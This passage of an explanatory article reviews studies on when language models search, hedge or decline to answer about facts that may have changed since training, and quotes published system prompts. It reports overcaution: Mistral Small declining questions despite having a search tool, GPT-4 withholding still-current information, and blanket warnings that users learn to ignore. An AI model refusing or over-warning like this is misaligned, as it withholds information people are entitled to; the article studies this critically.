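Whenever a model didn't search, it got the answer wrong. But the models skipped the search on only 6% to 13% of the questions, while the separate program raised accuracy by 19 to 25 percentage points, so most of the improvement must have come from better queries or better results. Kale attributed roughly half of the failed searches, or slightly fewer, to badly worded queries, and a similar share to poor or outdated sources. Models seldom misread a good source.

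The wording of a question also affects whether models search. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested models on 200 multiple-choice questions about news published on 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' cutoffs, and 200 about widely known facts. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 90% to 92% of the news questions and 1% of the familiar ones. When a news question contained a cue such as a year or the word "latest", they searched 98% to 99% of the time. Without such a cue, GPT-5 mini searched 82% of the time and Grok 4 Fast 77%.

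People who ask which drug to take or how to call a library function seldom add "as of today", so a model may be least likely to search on the questions where an outdated answer would do the most harm. The study was small and didn't test such questions. Because of a programming error, GPT-5 mini never received the instruction to search only for current or obscure information.

Some models seem to detect a gap in their knowledge but don't search for the missing information. Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions, although it was right 38 times out of 39 when it did. On most of the others it chose "Not enough information to answer", even though it had a search tool that could have supplied the information.

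Searching can also make a model answer questions it should decline. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. On average, search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the share of unanswerable questions that models correctly declined from 54.7% to 47.7%. It also doubled the computation used per correct response.

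None of those questions specifically tested outdated facts, but Prior and colleagues saw something similar with amended German laws. Claude Sonnet 3.7 sometimes declined to answer from memory but never declined with search, even though more than a third of its conclusions were still wrong.

Telling a model to rely on the current date can help it use search results. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) tested eight models over six days in January 2026. The models often relied on the short excerpts in search results instead of opening an authoritative site, and DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy varied between 30.1% and 41.6% within 24 hours. An instruction to prioritize the current time over dates in retrieved pages raised accuracy on one group of questions, but only to 40.4%.

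### Hedging without search

A model that can't search can still tell the user how much to rely on its answer, such as when someone asks in December 2026 who leads a country and the model's training data ends in January.

| Hedge | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated statement | "As of January 2026, the prime minister was Smith." | Stays true whatever happened later | Leaves the user to judge whether things have changed |
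| Probability | "There is about a 20% chance that someone else is now in office." | Shows how much doubt is reasonable | Depends on a rough estimate |
| Blanket disclaimer | "My information may be out of date." | Needs no judgment | Is the same for every question |
| Refusal | "I can't answer questions about current events." | Never gives an outdated name | Withholds a name that is probably still right |

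A dated statement is usually the best choice. It takes three or four extra words, and a user who knows about a recent election can correct for it at once. If the model knows of a reason to expect a change, such as an election due in October, it should mention that too.

Including a date doesn't make a dismissive answer acceptable. CJR concedes that Perplexity's answer about Maduro, which included a date, was technically accurate, but criticizes it for implying that the user had been misled.

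The more likely a fact is to have changed, the more strongly a model should hedge. It can name the capital of Argentina without comment, and it can name the head of government as of a stated date. A library that updates every three months will almost certainly have a newer version after 11 months, so the model should say that first and give the version number it knows only as a starting point.

The more harm a mistake could do, the more strongly the model should urge the user to check. The drug guideline is slightly less likely to have changed than the head of government, but an outdated recommendation could injure someone. The model should therefore name the guideline and its year, and refer the user to the current version or a pharmacist before they act on the answer.

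Stated probabilities would be the most informative hedge if models could estimate them well. Kale asked models how confident they were in their answers about fixed facts. Without search, confidence and accuracy differed by 8 to 14 percentage points on average, which is close enough to be useful. With search, the gap was 17 to 27 points. Overconfidence, Kale's explanation, can't fully explain the larger gap. GPT-5 was right 91% of the time with search, so even if it had claimed to be certain of every answer, the gap would have been only 9 points instead of the 17 reported. Because the facts were fixed, the results don't show whether models can estimate the risk that an answer has changed since their cutoff.

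### The cost of unnecessary warnings

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 80 about facts with a 0.5% chance of having changed and 20 about facts with a 20% chance. On average, 4.4 of its answers will be out of date. If it adds a warning to every answer, a user who checks each answer with a warning makes 100 checks and finds all 4.4. If it warns only about the 20 facts more likely to have changed, the user makes 20 checks and finds 4 on average. The other 80 checks would find an average of only 0.4 more outdated answers.

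Most people won't make 100 checks. If fewer than one warning in twenty turns out to matter, they may start ignoring all of them, including the one on an outdated drug recommendation. This is a judgment, because the tests described here score the model's answer and don't measure how users react to it. The Tow Center's concern that a confident denial could convince people they have been manipulated is also a judgment, although a reasonable one.

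Refusing too often has a more direct cost. In Zhang and Choi's test, GPT-4 withheld a great deal of information that was still current.

### Testing whether models hedge

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models, all now old, on more than 35,000 questions that they shouldn't answer outright. One category, "stale", covers facts that may have changed since training. A model passes if it declines to answer or gives an approximate answer with a disclaimer about its cutoff.

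To find facts that had changed, the researchers compared the 28 October and 18 December 2024 versions of FreshQA, a regularly updated set of questions. If an answer had changed between those dates, the model was supposed to hedge. Models that were more accurate overall tended to be worse at hedging on these questions. Post-training didn't simply fix the problem, because in one family it made models more likely to hedge on stale questions that were supposed to get a direct answer.

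That second result may partly reflect how the benchmark defines an unnecessary hedge. If an answer stayed the same over those seven weeks, the model was supposed to give it without a warning. But a model can't know which answers changed after its training. If 100 facts each have a 10% chance of having changed, a model that sensibly adds a date to every answer will hedge on the ten or so that changed, but the benchmark would count its other 90 or so hedges as mistakes. A fairer test would check whether models hedge more strongly on the kinds of facts that change more often.

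The results also depend on which questions are used. In the full benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B hedged on 95% of the stale questions where hedging was the right response, but in a smaller version meant for quick tests, it hedged on only 74%.

Pathirage and Srijomkwan compared news questions with questions about familiar facts. Without search, their five models chose "Not enough information" for 43% to 77% of the news questions and no more than 0.5% of the familiar ones, so they could evidently tell the two groups apart. When they did answer a news question, they were right 69% to 79% of the time, partly because some answers were easy to guess from the options. But a question about yesterday's gold price looks unfamiliar, whereas one about an officeholder who has since been replaced has a familiar answer. The test is therefore weak evidence of whether models hedge when they remember an answer that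 used to be right.

### What developers instruct

Anthropic publishes the main system prompts for its Claude apps in *System Prompts* (2026). In the prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic gives the model's reliable cutoff as the end of January 2026 and tells Claude to answer as "a highly informed individual in January 2026" would if talking to someone on the current date, which software inserts into the prompt. When asked about officeholders and other current matters, Claude should give the latest information it has, say that it may be outdated and suggest turning on web search. The prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.6 has almost the same wording, with August 2025 as the cutoff.

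This is close to the dated statement in the table above, and it gives the model both dates it needs to work out how much time has passed. The model still has to judge which facts are likely to have changed. Anthropic asks Claude to give a warning wherever its knowledge "could be superseded", which taken literally covers almost everything, but to mention its cutoff only when relevant.

Anthropic also tells Claude to avoid confirming or denying claims it can't check about events after its training cutoff. This instruction would have prevented a flat denial of Maduro's capture, but it is more cautious than necessary for some events. A model with a January 2026 cutoff can be almost certain by December that the summer's football World Cup took place, even though it can't know who won.

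Kirichenko and colleagues tested a prompt with a very similar sentence about "a highly informed individual in December 2023" and found that it made models more likely to hedge. The prompt also included other instructions, such as answering "I don't know" when evidence is insufficient and asking the user to clarify vague questions, which may have caused the improvement. The researchers also left out the current date. They told the model to imagine talking to someone from "the above date", but the only date above was the cutoff.

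*ViAdminShift* found, for four models asked about Vietnam's administrative reform, that a current date in the system prompt can affect answers even without advice on hedging. The paper distinguishes this from a date in the question, which the model may take as the period the user is asking about rather than the date of the conversation.

Sometimes Anthropic tells the model what has happened since its cutoff. The November prompt in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), a page in the Indonesian edition of its documentation, gives a cutoff of May 2026. It also includes a notice that in June Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 because of American export controls, then restored it less than three weeks later. These events came after the training data ended, so "Claude knows about them only from this notice". The notice instructs Claude to confirm the events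 if asked and to look for newer information when it can search. Willison (2026), a blogger who tracks changes to these prompts, describes the notice as a way to prevent wrong answers about the export controls.

Such a notice corrects a model's outdated knowledge directly and with little effort, and Anthropic can revise it in a day. On 9 November 2026, for instance, the company replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 in the prompt's list of its latest models. But someone has to anticipate each question, so notices can cover only a few of the many facts that change after a cutoff.

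The same prompt covers a high-stakes case: if a user asks how much of an over-the-counter medicine to give a child, Claude should search for the product's label and check it against an official copy. If it can't search or can't find the label, it should give no number from memory and refer the user to the label, a pharmacist or a doctor. The prompt explains that doses depend on the product and the child's weight, but the rule also protects against outdated doses. For ordinary questions, Anthropic asks Claude to keep caveats brief.

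The published prompts don't include all the instructions Anthropic gives its models. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, asked Fable 5.1 about an instruction missing from its published prompt. According to the model's reply, Anthropic adds separate blocks for features such as web search. If that is right, the rules on when to search may be among the unpublished parts.

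OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document on how the company's models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the harm from a model's mistakes. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) presents the document as a target for the models, not as a description of how they already behave.

Anthropic's published prompts apply only to its own apps. A company that builds a product on Claude through the API has to give the model the current date, its training cutoff and any advice on hedging.
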